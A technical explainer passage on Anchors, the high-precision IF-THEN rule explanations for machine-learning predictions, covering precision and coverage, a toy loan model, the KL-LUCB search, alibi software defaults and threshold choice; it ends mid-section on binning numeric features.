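# Anchors: high-precision IF-THEN explanations, their fidelity and their stability

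## What an anchor rule says, and how precision and coverage are defined

An anchor is an IF-THEN rule that explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. When the IF part holds, the model almost always gives that same prediction, whatever the rest of the input is. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example from sentiment analysis, the task of labeling text as positive or negative. Their neural network, trained on reviews, labeled the sentence "This movie is not bad." as positive. That prediction has this anchor: IF the sentence contains "not" and "bad", THEN the model predicts positive. If the other words are replaced with similar ones, the model should still predict positive at least 95% of the time.

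The model here is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns a label. Researchers call the method model-agnostic because it can find an anchor by sending the model inputs and reading the labels it returns, without access to its internals. The instance is the single input whose prediction someone wants to understand, such as the sentence above. To find out which parts of the instance matter, the method queries the model on altered versions of it, called perturbed samples.

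Perturbed samples come from a probability distribution D, which someone has to choose. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words at random with others of the same part of speech, favoring words close in meaning, so that the result still read as a sentence. For tables, they took replacement values from real rows of a validation dataset. For photographs, they kept some patches and pasted another picture over the rest, which produces unrealistic images. In all three cases the explanation is local, meaning that it describes the model's behavior only around one instance.

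Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced an earlier local explanation method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before they published anchors. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It switches parts of the instance off at random (words in a text, patches in an image), records the model's probability for each altered version, and gives more weight to versions that are close to the original. It then fits a linear formula with only a handful of features to the weighted results and reports the coefficients. For a patient whom a model labels as having flu, the output might be a positive weight on "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative one on "no fatigue". An explanation that gives each feature a number like this is called a feature attribution. SHAP, which calculates these numbers using a method from game theory, is the other well-known example.

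A linear explanation does not state where it applies. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which is correct around that sentence. A user who applies that weight to a sentence with "not good" will predict the wrong label. The LIME paper calls for local fidelity, meaning agreement with the model in the vicinity of the instance, and notes that one can estimate this agreement on the samples and show it to the user. But a fidelity score does not show how far the vicinity extends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats anchors as a boundary case because they output a local rule, which states the conditions under which it applies, while LIME outputs a local linear model.

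The workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) first stated the idea, under the name aLIME. In its example, a model almost always predicts a salary of at most $50,000 for anyone not educated beyond high school. The paper defined precision as the 2018 version does, but its method searched for the shortest rule that was precise enough, and it gave no formula for coverage.

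### The definitions

A condition is a test on one feature, such as whether the word "bad" is present, income is high, or age lies between 28 and 37. A rule A joins conditions with AND. A(z) = 1 if the sample z satisfies every condition in A, and A(z) = 0 otherwise. The model's prediction on z is f(z), and x is the instance being explained. For numeric features, it helps to picture the rule as a box around x, possibly open on some sides, as in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

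Precision is the share of perturbed samples inside the box that get the same prediction as the instance:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when they don't, so its average is the proportion of matches. D(z | A) is the distribution D restricted to samples that satisfy the rule. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines this restriction as discarding every sample that fails the rule, then rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

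Coverage is the size of the box, measured as the share of all samples from D that fall inside it:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)]$$

A rule is an anchor for x if x itself satisfies it and its precision reaches a threshold τ:

$$A(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 in their examples. When several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

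An anchor's precision measures how often the model's prediction f(z) matches its original prediction f(x). The true answer isn't part of the formula, unlike elsewhere in machine learning, where precision measures how often a model's positive predictions are correct. A wrong prediction about an applicant can therefore still have a high-precision anchor.

The search procedure can't compute these averages exactly on a real model, so it estimates them from samples and allows a small probability δ that a claim about precision is false because of sampling error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses δ for a different quantity, the share of exceptions a rule may have, and writes the precision threshold as 1 − δ.

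### A toy loan model

For example, suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has high income, has low debt, and owns a home. The model approves applicants who have high income and at least one of the other two features. D is uniform over the eight possible applicants, and the instance to be explained is an applicant with all three features, whom the model approves. These three conditions form eight possible rules, including the empty rule, which every sample satisfies.

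| Rule | Cases that satisfy it | Of these, approved | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty rule) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 1 |
| income high | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| debt low | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| owner | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| debt low AND owner | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income high AND debt low | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| income high AND owner | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| income high AND debt low AND owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

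"Income high" is the best single condition, but one in four high-income applicants is refused (the one with high debt and no home), so its precision of 3/4 is below τ = 0.95. Adding either of the other conditions removes that exception and raises precision to 1, but halves the coverage. Each added condition can only shrink the box or leave it unchanged, and it may not raise precision. For example, going from "debt low" to "debt low AND owner" halves the coverage and leaves precision at 1/2.

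The full rule, at one end of the table, matches only the instance being explained, so its precision is 1 for any model. Precision alone therefore can't be the goal. The 2018 paper gives a realistic example from census data that comes close to a full rule. A prediction near the model's decision boundary needed nine conditions, including country, race, marital status, age bracket and occupation, because almost any change to that person flipped the label. At the other end, the empty rule can also be an anchor. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation page for a widely available implementation, warns that this happens with very imbalanced data. If a fraud detector outputs "no fraud" on 97% of samples, the empty rule has precision 0.97 for any transaction given that label, so the explanation needs no features.

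The two best rules in the table, "income high AND debt low" and "income high AND owner", have the same precision and coverage, so the definition does not determine which one to choose. The choice matters to the applicant because one explanation mentions her debts and the other her house. Günther and colleagues note more generally that anchors, unlike SHAP values, are not always unique.

It is instructive to set a linear explanation beside the table. Ordinary least squares on the eight cases, without LIME's extra weight on samples near the instance, gives

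$$-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{income} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{debt} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{owner}$$

where each feature counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. As a ranking this is sensible: income matters most and the other two matter equally, which a single anchor would hide. But for the applicant with high income, high debt and no home the formula gives exactly 1/2, while the model refuses. Nothing in the three weights marks this applicant as a problem. Someone holding the rule "income high AND debt low" can see immediately that it doesn't apply to her.

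### Sufficient, not necessary

An anchor gives a condition under which the prediction (almost always) follows, but the same prediction can also occur when that condition isn't met. Six of the eight applicants don't meet the rule "income high AND debt low". The model refuses five of them and approves the sixth, who has high income, high debt and a home. A user who took the rule to mean "no low debt, no loan" would wrongly predict a refusal for the sixth. When an anchor doesn't apply, it can't be used to predict the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the sentiment rule the same way, saying that the user lacks the information to predict the label if "not" or "bad" is missing from a sentence.

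Refused applicants need separate rules. For anyone with low income, the rule "income low" has coverage 1/2 and precision 1, because the model predicts refusal in all four such cases. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, use a very similar loan example, in which an applicant's low income alone determines the refusal with high probability. They also note that logicians call an explanation a sufficient reason if its features determine the prediction with certainty. An anchor relaxes this requirement by allowing a few exceptions. Both two-condition anchors in the toy model are sufficient reasons, but an anchor for a real model at τ = 0.95 need not be.

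"With certainty" and "with high probability" both depend on which inputs count, so a precision figure is incomplete without its D. If D in the toy model changes so that 90% of samples have low debt and, independently, 90% own a home, only 1% of high-income samples have neither low debt nor a home. The precision of "income high" then rises from 0.75 to 0.99, and this single condition becomes an anchor with coverage 1/2, even though the model hasn't changed.

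The dependence is sharper for text, because a text can be extended with more words. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, use a stricter standard, under which a part of the input is sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. By that standard the word "great" can't explain a positive label, even when it is the whole review, because "not great" contains it too. They searched ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment for inputs contained in others with a different label, and found them in nine, so no classifier that fits those labels can have fully sufficient explanations of this kind. Anchors avoid this result only because they have to meet a weaker standard, precision under D. The usual text samplers replace words already in the sentence and never insert a "not", so the rule that keeps every word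 always has precision 1 under D. The problem can't arise in a table with a fixed set of columns, because no row contains another.

### Coverage of what?

The formula defines coverage over D, but published coverage figures are often not computed over D. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives an anchor for a restaurant review that praises the menu and the food and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". The anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", and has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. The coverage figure means that 12% of the reviews in a collection contain all four words.

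Coverage would be different under D. Lopardo and colleagues show that the default text sampler in effect keeps each word outside the rule with probability 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with a placeholder. Starting from the empty rule, the chance that four particular words are all kept is (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06. Any other four words in the review would give the same result, however rare or common they are in real reviews. So with this sampler, coverage under D depends on little besides the rule's length, while coverage over a collection measures how often the rule would apply. The two kinds of coverage are much closer for tables, because there D draws on real rows. In one of Seldon's census examples, the rule "never married AND own child" for a low-income prediction has precision 1.00 and coverage 0.13. That coverage can reasonably be read as roughly 13% of the people in the data.

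In what follows, coverage means the share of samples from D unless the text names another population.

### Fidelity and two kinds of stability

Fidelity is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. Precision measures a rule's fidelity in the region where the rule applies. Yu and colleagues also count coverage as part of faithfulness, but separating coverage from faithfulness is clearer, because an explanation can be faithful and still useless. In the limiting case, described by Günther and colleagues, an explanation merely repeats the prediction. It is perfectly faithful but adds nothing, and the full rule in the toy model is barely better.

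Rerun stability is how similar the rules are when the same instance and model are explained again with fresh random samples. Input stability is how similar the rules are for slightly different instances that get the same prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, makes the same distinction but uses the names consistency (identical inputs should have identical explanations) and continuity (similar inputs should have similar ones). Many papers write only "stability", so the reader has to check the experiment to know which kind they mean. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports the similarity of rules over ten runs on one instance, which is rerun stability. *ABLE* (2025) adds a little random noise to the instance before explaining it a second time, which is closer to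 input stability.

The toy model shows how the three properties differ. Suppose one run returns "income high AND debt low" for the applicant with all three features, and the next run returns "income high AND owner". Both rules have precision 1, so fidelity is perfect, but rerun stability is poor. Now take two neighboring applicants whom the model also approves. One has high income and low debt but no home, and the other has high income and a home but high debt. Because a rule must hold for its own instance, each applicant has exactly one best anchor, which must mention debt for the first applicant and the home for the second. The rules differ because of how the model works, and an explanation method that returned the same rule for both applicants would be wrong about one of them.

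## How the algorithm finds an anchor

Finding an anchor is a search problem: of all the rules that qualify, the search should return the one with the largest coverage. Because it can only estimate precision from samples, Ribeiro and colleagues require the precision condition to hold with high probability:

$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

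A rule's precision under D is fixed, so the probability in this formula comes from the random samples the search draws. If a rule's true precision is below τ, the test passes it in at most a fraction δ of runs.

### Why exact search is infeasible

Each condition of the instance can be included in a rule or left out, so d conditions give 2^d possible rules. The toy loan model has 8 rules, a census record with 12 features has 4,096, and a 30-word review has over a billion. Each rule needs its own model queries. Ribeiro and colleagues considered labeling one very large set of samples and running an existing rule-learning method on it, but judged that this would take too many queries, especially for text.

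A fast exact method probably doesn't exist. Koriche and Bounia collect earlier results about local explanations when D is uniform. Deciding whether some rule with at most k conditions reaches precision τ is NP-hard for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. (For an NP-hard problem, nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe there is none.) For both kinds of model, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a rule whose length is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero. The full rule has d conditions, so returning it already guarantees a factor of d, and almost any better guarantee is NP-hard. These results concern the number of conditions, whereas anchors maximize coverage. But with yes/no features and a uniform D, each condition halves the coverage, so the shortest rule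 also has the largest coverage.

Koriche and Bounia's own theorem concerns global explanations, which describe a model's behavior over all inputs. A global explanation is a set of at most k features, and its score is the probability that two random inputs that agree on those features get the same label. They prove that an algorithm with query access to the model can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set whose score is within ε of the best. The algorithm's running time grows steeply with k but only polynomially with the number of features d, a property called fixed-parameter tractability. The proof assumes that the features are independent under D and that every value has nonzero probability.

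The average over all inputs is therefore easier to optimize than the explanation of one input. But it is little help to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused her, and optimizing it is slow. With k = 5, one run took 4 to 41 minutes on datasets of 8 to 20 features, while a simple method that adds one feature at a time finished in a fraction of a second. Anchors use a search of this simpler kind.

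### Adding one condition at a time

The algorithm starts with an empty rule. In each round, it adds each unused condition to the current rule separately to form candidates, estimates their precision, and keeps the best. The greedy version keeps only one rule per round and stops as soon as that rule qualifies as an anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this version. The search never removes a condition, so a poor early choice is permanent. It also ignores coverage and returns the shortest anchor it finds, in the expectation that short rules tend to have high coverage.

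"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" uses beam search for all its examples and experiments. Beam search keeps the B best candidates in each round (B = 10 in the paper) and extends all of them in the next. Whenever a kept candidate qualifies as an anchor, the algorithm saves it if its coverage is larger than that of the best anchor so far. It keeps searching after it finds the first anchor, because three common conditions can cover more samples than two rare ones. It discards any candidate whose coverage is no larger than the best anchor's, because adding conditions can never increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the saved anchor.

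The search always ends within d rounds, because by then it can reach the full rule, which always qualifies. Computing coverage takes no model queries, since coverage depends only on D and the rule. Seldon's software library alibi estimates coverage by drawing 10,000 samples once, before the search begins, and counting how many satisfy each rule.

### Choosing which candidates to sample

Estimating precision takes most of the computation. With 12 candidates and 1,000 samples each, a single round would require 12,000 model queries, most of them for clearly worse candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull an arm, the algorithm draws one sample that satisfies the rule, queries the model, and scores 1 if the label matches the instance's label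 and 0 if it doesn't. The average payout of an arm is the precision of its rule. The goal is to identify the best arm with few pulls, so winnings along the way don't matter as they would to a gambler.

For this it uses KL-LUCB, a method from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. They compared "racing", which samples all surviving arms equally and eliminates the worst, with "smart sampling", which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next, and found strong evidence for smart sampling. KL-LUCB works that way. To find a single best candidate, it repeats these steps:

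1. Take the candidate A with the highest observed precision.
2. Take its closest rival A′, the other candidate with the highest upper confidence bound.
3. Draw more samples for both and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the upper bound of A′ exceeds the lower bound of A by no more than the tolerance ε.

To find the B best candidates, Seldon's code compares the weakest member of the current top B (the one with the lowest lower bound) with the strongest candidate outside it. Clearly weak candidates get few samples.

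The bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a true precision q fits an observed precision p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. After n samples with observed precision p, the confidence interval contains every q for which n · KL(p, q) ≤ β. More samples narrow the interval, and a larger β widens it. Seldon's code sets

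$$\beta = L + \ln L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{405.5 \, K \, t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

where K is the number of candidates in the round and t counts the comparisons made so far. K and t are in the formula because each extra candidate and each extra look at the data gives chance another opportunity to mislead. If A* is the candidate whose true precision is highest, the candidate A that KL-LUCB selects satisfies

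$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \mathrm{prec}(A^*) - \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

### The toy loan model in two rounds

We use the lender's model again, with the applicant who has high income, low debt and a home. We set B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, and the search draws samples in batches of 100. The empty rule has precision 3/8, which is below τ, so the search continues.

In round 1, the candidates are "income high", "debt low" and "owner", with true precisions 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. The income rule has the highest estimated precision from the start, so it gets a batch of samples in every comparison, while the other two take turns as the second rule. Suppose that after four comparisons the labels match in 300 of 400 samples for income, 104 of 200 for debt and 98 of 200 for owner. The formula gives β ≈ 14.3, which puts the lower bound for income at 0.62 and the upper bound for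 debt at 0.70. This overlap of 0.08 is within the tolerance, so the search selects "income high" after 800 queries. That rule isn't an anchor, because even its upper bound is far below 0.95.

In round 2, the candidates are "income high AND debt low" and "income high AND owner". Both have precision 1, so every sample matches. After 200 samples each, both rules have a lower bound of 0.94 and an upper bound of 1, and the search stops. This shows that neither rule is much better than the other, which is all that KL-LUCB guarantees. Seldon's code then takes whichever rule comes last in its sorted list. On a real model, the observed precisions of two such rules would usually differ slightly, and the choice would depend on the random samples.

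The winning two-condition rule passes the anchor test with 200 matches out of 200 and has coverage 1/4. Its only possible extension is the full rule, which has coverage 1/8, so the search discards the extension and returns the two-condition rule. With B = 10, the search would have kept all three conditions in round 1 and, on a problem this small, would have examined every rule that mattered.

### What it costs to certify a rule

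The algorithm uses separate tests to select a candidate rule and to certify it as an anchor. A selected rule only has to be about as precise as its rivals, which may all be imprecise, so the algorithm then compares the bounds on the rule's precision with τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the algorithm keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it.

A simplified version of the bound, with β = ln(1/δ), shows how many samples this takes. The lower bound passes τ when n · KL(p, τ) exceeds ln(1/δ), so

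$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}(p, \tau)}$$

For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 this gives:

| Observed precision p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 |
| 0.99 | about 120 |
| 0.97 | about 610 |
| 0.955 | about 11,000 |

When a rule's true precision p is close to the threshold τ, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. If τ is 0.95, a rule whose true precision is almost exactly 0.95 could keep the search sampling almost indefinitely. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when two candidates are nearly equal, and suggest a larger ε, a larger δ or a cap on the number of samples.

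KL bounds need fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how little a proportion near 1 varies and would need about 940 samples at an observed precision of 0.99. But the bound inside KL-LUCB is stricter than the one in the simplified count, because it also accounts for the number of candidates and comparisons. With 12 candidates, its β is about 14 at the first comparison, whereas ln(1/δ) is 3, so certifying a rule with that β would take more than four times as many samples as the table shows.

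### What the guarantee covers

The procedure in the 2018 paper supports two statistical claims. A certified rule has precision of at least τ under D, and the candidates kept in each round are within ε of the best in that round. Either claim may fail with a small probability, which δ is meant to limit. The precision claim applies to each rule separately, so if a bank explains 1,000 decisions with δ = 0.05, some of its rules, possibly dozens, may fall short of τ.

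The returned rule may not have the largest possible coverage, even though that is the goal of the optimization problem. Each round ranks candidates by precision, so the search can miss a condition that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features and its label depends only on whether two of them are equal. Under a uniform D, every single condition has precision 1/2, as does the empty rule, so the first choice is effectively random. With B = 1, the search keeps adding irrelevant conditions until it picks one of the two relevant ones, after which adding the other raises precision to 1. The resulting rule has eight conditions on average, although two would be enough. An eight-condition rule has coverage 1/256, compared with 1/4 for the two-condition rule. With B = 10, the first round keeps at least one of the two relevant conditions in about three runs out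 of four, and the search then finds the short rule in the next round.

Koriche and Bounia measured this weakness in their global setting, using labels that depend on whether an even number of hidden features is switched on. When two or more features were hidden, a greedy method found the best explanation in 7 of 120 runs, while their own algorithm found it every time. The greedy method was also less repeatable on real data. In six runs of each method on each of 45 combinations of dataset and explanation size, their algorithm always returned the same features for all 45 combinations, while the greedy method did so for 24.

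The algorithm also doesn't guarantee a unique rule. Any candidate within ε of the best satisfies the selection claim, and any rule above τ satisfies the precision claim, so two runs can return different rules without either being wrong. The final comparison adds more randomness because it uses estimated coverages without accounting for their sampling error. With 10,000 samples, a coverage of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.003, which is enough to reverse the order of two rules with nearly equal coverage.

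### What the software does differently

Many people compute anchors with alibi, whose settings are looser than those in the paper. The function that users call for tables, documented in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, has defaults that override those of the inner search function, documented in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*.

| Setting | 2018 paper | alibi, function for tables | alibi, inner search |
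|---|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | `threshold` = 0.95 | `desired_confidence` = 1.0 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | `tau` = 0.15 | `epsilon` = 0.1 |
| Error rate δ | 0.05 | `delta` = 0.1 | `delta` = 0.05 |
| Beam width B | 10 | `beam_size` = 1 | `beam_size` = 1 |
| Margin when certifying | none | not listed | `epsilon_stop` = 0.05 |

The parameter names in alibi are easy to confuse with the paper's symbols, because `tau` is the tolerance that the paper calls ε, while the paper's τ is called `threshold`. If someone sets `tau` to 0.95, intending to set the precision threshold, the search will accept a candidate 95 percentage points worse than the best, and KL-LUCB will stop almost at once. With `beam_size` = 1, alibi runs the greedy search that Ribeiro and colleagues decided against.

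Seldon's documentation states the paper's requirement that a rule's precision be at least the threshold τ with confidence 1 − δ, but its source code allows a margin of 0.05. A rule passes if its observed precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. At τ = 0.95, passing therefore only certifies that precision exceeds 0.90. With this margin and δ = 0.05, a rule with an observed precision of 0.955 passes after about 145 samples instead of 11,000.

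When a rule's observed precision is below τ, the code applies a stricter test and draws more samples only if the upper bound is at least τ + 0.05. At τ = 0.95, the upper bound would have to be 1, which is impossible for a rule with a few mismatches in a hundred samples, so the code rejects the rule immediately. A rule with a true precision of 0.97 has about an 8% chance of showing six or more mismatches in its first 100 samples. If the search tests it at that point, it will reject a valid anchor and add another condition. A second run on the same instance may accept the shorter rule.

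The empty rule is an even clearer case, because the code tests it differently. The search returns it only if its lower bound is above τ, but stops sampling once the bound is above τ − ε, long before it would normally reach τ. The fraud detector, for example, outputs "no fraud" on 97% of samples. With alibi's defaults, the search returns the empty rule only if at most one of the first 100 samples disagrees, which happens in about one run in five. In the other runs, it looks for a condition to add, although the detector almost always outputs "no fraud" without one. If most single conditions have a precision near 0.97, the search picks among them by chance.

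How does the code correct δ for repeated tests? During selection, the terms K and t in β make the correction within each round. During certification, the code uses

$$\beta = \ln\frac{1 + (B - 1)\,m}{\delta}$$

where m is the number of possible conditions. With B = 10 and m = 12, β is 7.7, about two and a half times ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05. With the default B = 1 the formula reduces to ln(1/δ), so there is no correction at all. The code checks the bounds again after every batch of 100 samples without adjusting them, and it makes no allowance for testing new rules in each round. If each of five rounds carried a 5% risk of a false pass, the only safe statement about the whole search would be that the risk is at most 25%. The samples that made a candidate look best in the selection stage also count towards its certification, which favors lucky candidates. The true error rate may still be modest,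 but nobody should read δ as the exact probability that a returned rule is below the threshold.

Sometimes no rule reaches the precision threshold. In theory the full rule always does, but alibi sorts numeric features into bins, so even the full rule can cover people other than the applicant, some with a different prediction. The library then logs a warning and returns the candidate with the highest estimated precision, although according to the documentation it returns the one with the highest coverage. This rule isn't an anchor, so users should check the reported precision before treating any output as one.

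### Running time and reused rules

Ribeiro and colleagues took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate each explanation in their paper, depending mostly on how long each model query took. Yu and colleagues found that the original algorithm took an average of 0.18 seconds for gradient-boosted trees on census data, 8.5 seconds for a random forest on the same data, and 61 seconds for an image classifier. It took 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also report that some settings need several hours per explanation. If the model is behind a paid interface, each sample also costs money.

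MAnchors shortens the search by storing rules from earlier explanations and reusing them. Complete anchors are too specific to fit a new input, so MAnchors saves an intermediate rule from partway through the search, with a precision of about 0.8 and larger coverage. When a new instance arrives, MAnchors looks for the most similar one in its memory. If nothing is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the intermediate rule. Otherwise, it adapts the stored rule by first replacing each condition with the closest feature of the new instance. For example, a rule containing "best", from a review that praises a movie, becomes a rule containing "nice" for a sentence about a helpful person. MAnchors then skips the early rounds of the search and adds conditions to the adapted rule in the usual way until its precision reaches τ.

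On Llama, this cut the average time from 513 to 59 seconds, a speed-up of 8.74 times, and used 87% fewer samples. The other models sped up by only 1.69 to 2.11 times, because their queries run quickly and sampling takes up less of the total time. In a further test with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-up was 4.56 times on movie reviews and 2.91 times on news articles.

Precision stayed nearly the same, since the search continues until the rule reaches the threshold. The losses were in coverage and length. On the Llama sentiment task, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, which is within the margin of error. Average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, which is outside the margin of error and gives the user about one more condition to read. These losses are modest partly because Yu and colleagues chose their settings so that coverage would change by less than 10% and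 length by less than 25%. On the movie reviews with Gemma, coverage dropped from 0.17 to 0.13, well outside the 10% limit.

Their experiments also set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the original method's default, although the 2018 paper used 0.05 and alibi uses 0.1. Taken literally, this value allows certification to be wrong more than half the time. Both methods ran with the same δ, so the speed comparison is fair, but the absolute times would probably be longer at δ = 0.05. Reuse also means that the same applicant and model can produce a different rule depending on which applications the system explained earlier.

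## Choosing the threshold, the feature bins and the perturbed samples

Before running a search, an analyst must choose the precision threshold τ, the cut points that divide numeric features into bins, and the distribution D that supplies the perturbed samples. Each choice changes what "95% precise" means, so two analysts can report a precision of 0.95 for the same prediction of the same model and be making different claims.

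### The threshold

In the toy loan model, the best rule changes in steps as τ rises. For the approved applicant with high income, low debt and a home, the empty rule meets any threshold up to 3/8, and "income high" meets any threshold up to 3/4. Above that, the rule needs two conditions. Raising τ from 0.74 to 0.76 therefore halves the coverage, and raising it further to 1 has no effect.

Over many instances, the steps average out to a trend. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) runs Anchors at three thresholds on 100 census records to explain an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It leaves the other settings at their defaults and takes precision and coverage from the Anchors software itself.

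| Threshold τ | Average number of conditions | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.887 | 0.234 |
| 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.893 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 |

The first increase in τ barely changed the rules' length or coverage. The second added nearly one condition per rule and cut coverage by almost a quarter. At thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, the average precision is below the threshold, so some of the returned rules aren't anchors by the software's own estimate. The averages don't show how many. An average of 0.93 could come from ninety rules at 0.97 and ten at 0.57, or from a hundred rules at 0.93.

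Anchors returned a rule for every record. REASONX, the tool that State and colleagues introduce, approximates the model with a small decision tree and reads its rules off the tree, but returns no rule when the tree's confidence is below a threshold. With a tree three levels deep, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced the share of records with a rule from 81% to 70% and increased the rules' average coverage from 0.61 to 0.69. State and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the records left without a rule. REASONX's averages are therefore hard to compare with those of Anchors, which include the difficult records.

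A higher threshold τ also produces more distinct anchors, so fewer instances share each one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) reports this for gradient-boosted trees on six datasets.

What does the user get in return? One benefit is fewer contradictions. Suppose an anchor for "approve" and an anchor for "refuse" both apply to the same applicant. Every sample in their overlap is an exception to one of the two rules, and exceptions can make up at most a share 1 − τ of each rule's samples. If both rules use the same D, then

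$$\mathrm{overlap} \leq (1 - \tau)\,\big(\mathrm{cov}(A_1) + \mathrm{cov}(A_2)\big)$$

Two rules that predict different classes, each with coverage 0.2, can overlap on at most 2% of all samples at τ = 0.95 and at most 8% at τ = 0.80. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be unlikely. If one occurs, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

The threshold limits how many exceptions a rule can have, but those exceptions can all fall in one group. When D in the toy model consists mostly of homeowners with low debt, "income high" has precision 0.99. The rule is wrong about every high-income applicant with high debt and no home, and these applicants make up the remaining 1%.

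### A valid anchor of little use

A high threshold can produce a long rule, such as the nine-condition rule in the 2018 paper. That rule explains a prediction that a married white man aged 28 to 37, a high-school graduate with a blue-collar job, earns more than $50,000. It fixes nine of the record's twelve features, leaving open only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours.

The model gave this prediction a probability of just 0.57, so the man's record is close to the decision boundary. This probability is the model's confidence about one record, whereas precision is the share of altered records that keep the label, regardless of the model's confidence in each.

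The rule meets the definition of an anchor, but it applies to very few other people and shows only that nearly every feature mattered. Seldon advises treating a long rule with small coverage as a hint that the instance is near the decision boundary. That is useful to know, but it could be stated without listing nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be better in such cases, because its weights at least show the direction of each feature's effect. They add that users may still apply those weights to people for whom the weights are wrong. Predictions of very rare classes can produce overly specific anchors for a similar reason.

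### When the empty rule is an anchor

At the other extreme, the search may return a rule with no conditions. The precision of the empty rule is the share of all samples from D that get the same label as the instance, so it is an anchor when

$$P_{D}\big(f(z) = f(x)\big) \geq \tau$$

The empty rule has a coverage of 1, the maximum. For any τ above 1/2, at most one label can have an empty anchor under a given D. The fraud detector outputs "no fraud" on 97% of samples, so the empty rule explains every cleared transaction and no flagged one.

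An empty anchor means that predicting "no fraud" without looking at the transaction is right often enough to satisfy τ. It doesn't mean that no feature matters to the model, since the detector uses features to decide which 3% of transactions to flag. At τ = 0.98, the anchor for the same transaction would need at least one condition.

Changing D is another way to get a non-empty rule. Suppose the detector clears 99% of transactions under $50, and an analyst reweights D so that flagged and cleared transactions are equally common. The empty rule's precision drops to 0.5, but the precision of "under $50" also drops, from 0.99 to about 0.75, because each flagged transaction now counts for much more. Both figures for "under $50" are correct for their own D, but only 0.99 describes the transactions that the detector normally receives. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the models for the tables in their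 2018 paper on balanced versions of the data, which makes very common labels less of a problem.

A nearly empty rule can be very informative. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor is the single word "What". The model also answers "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a meaningless question about a toenail in a flowchart. The short rule shows that the model's answer depends very little on the question.

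### Cutting numeric features into bins

A condition such as "age lies between 28 and 37" needs cut points, which Seldon's software places at percentiles of the training data before it searches for any explanation. The user can set the percentiles, and the documentation's example uses the 25th, 50th and 75th. Percentiles put similar numbers of people in each bin, but they don't depend on where the model changes its prediction.

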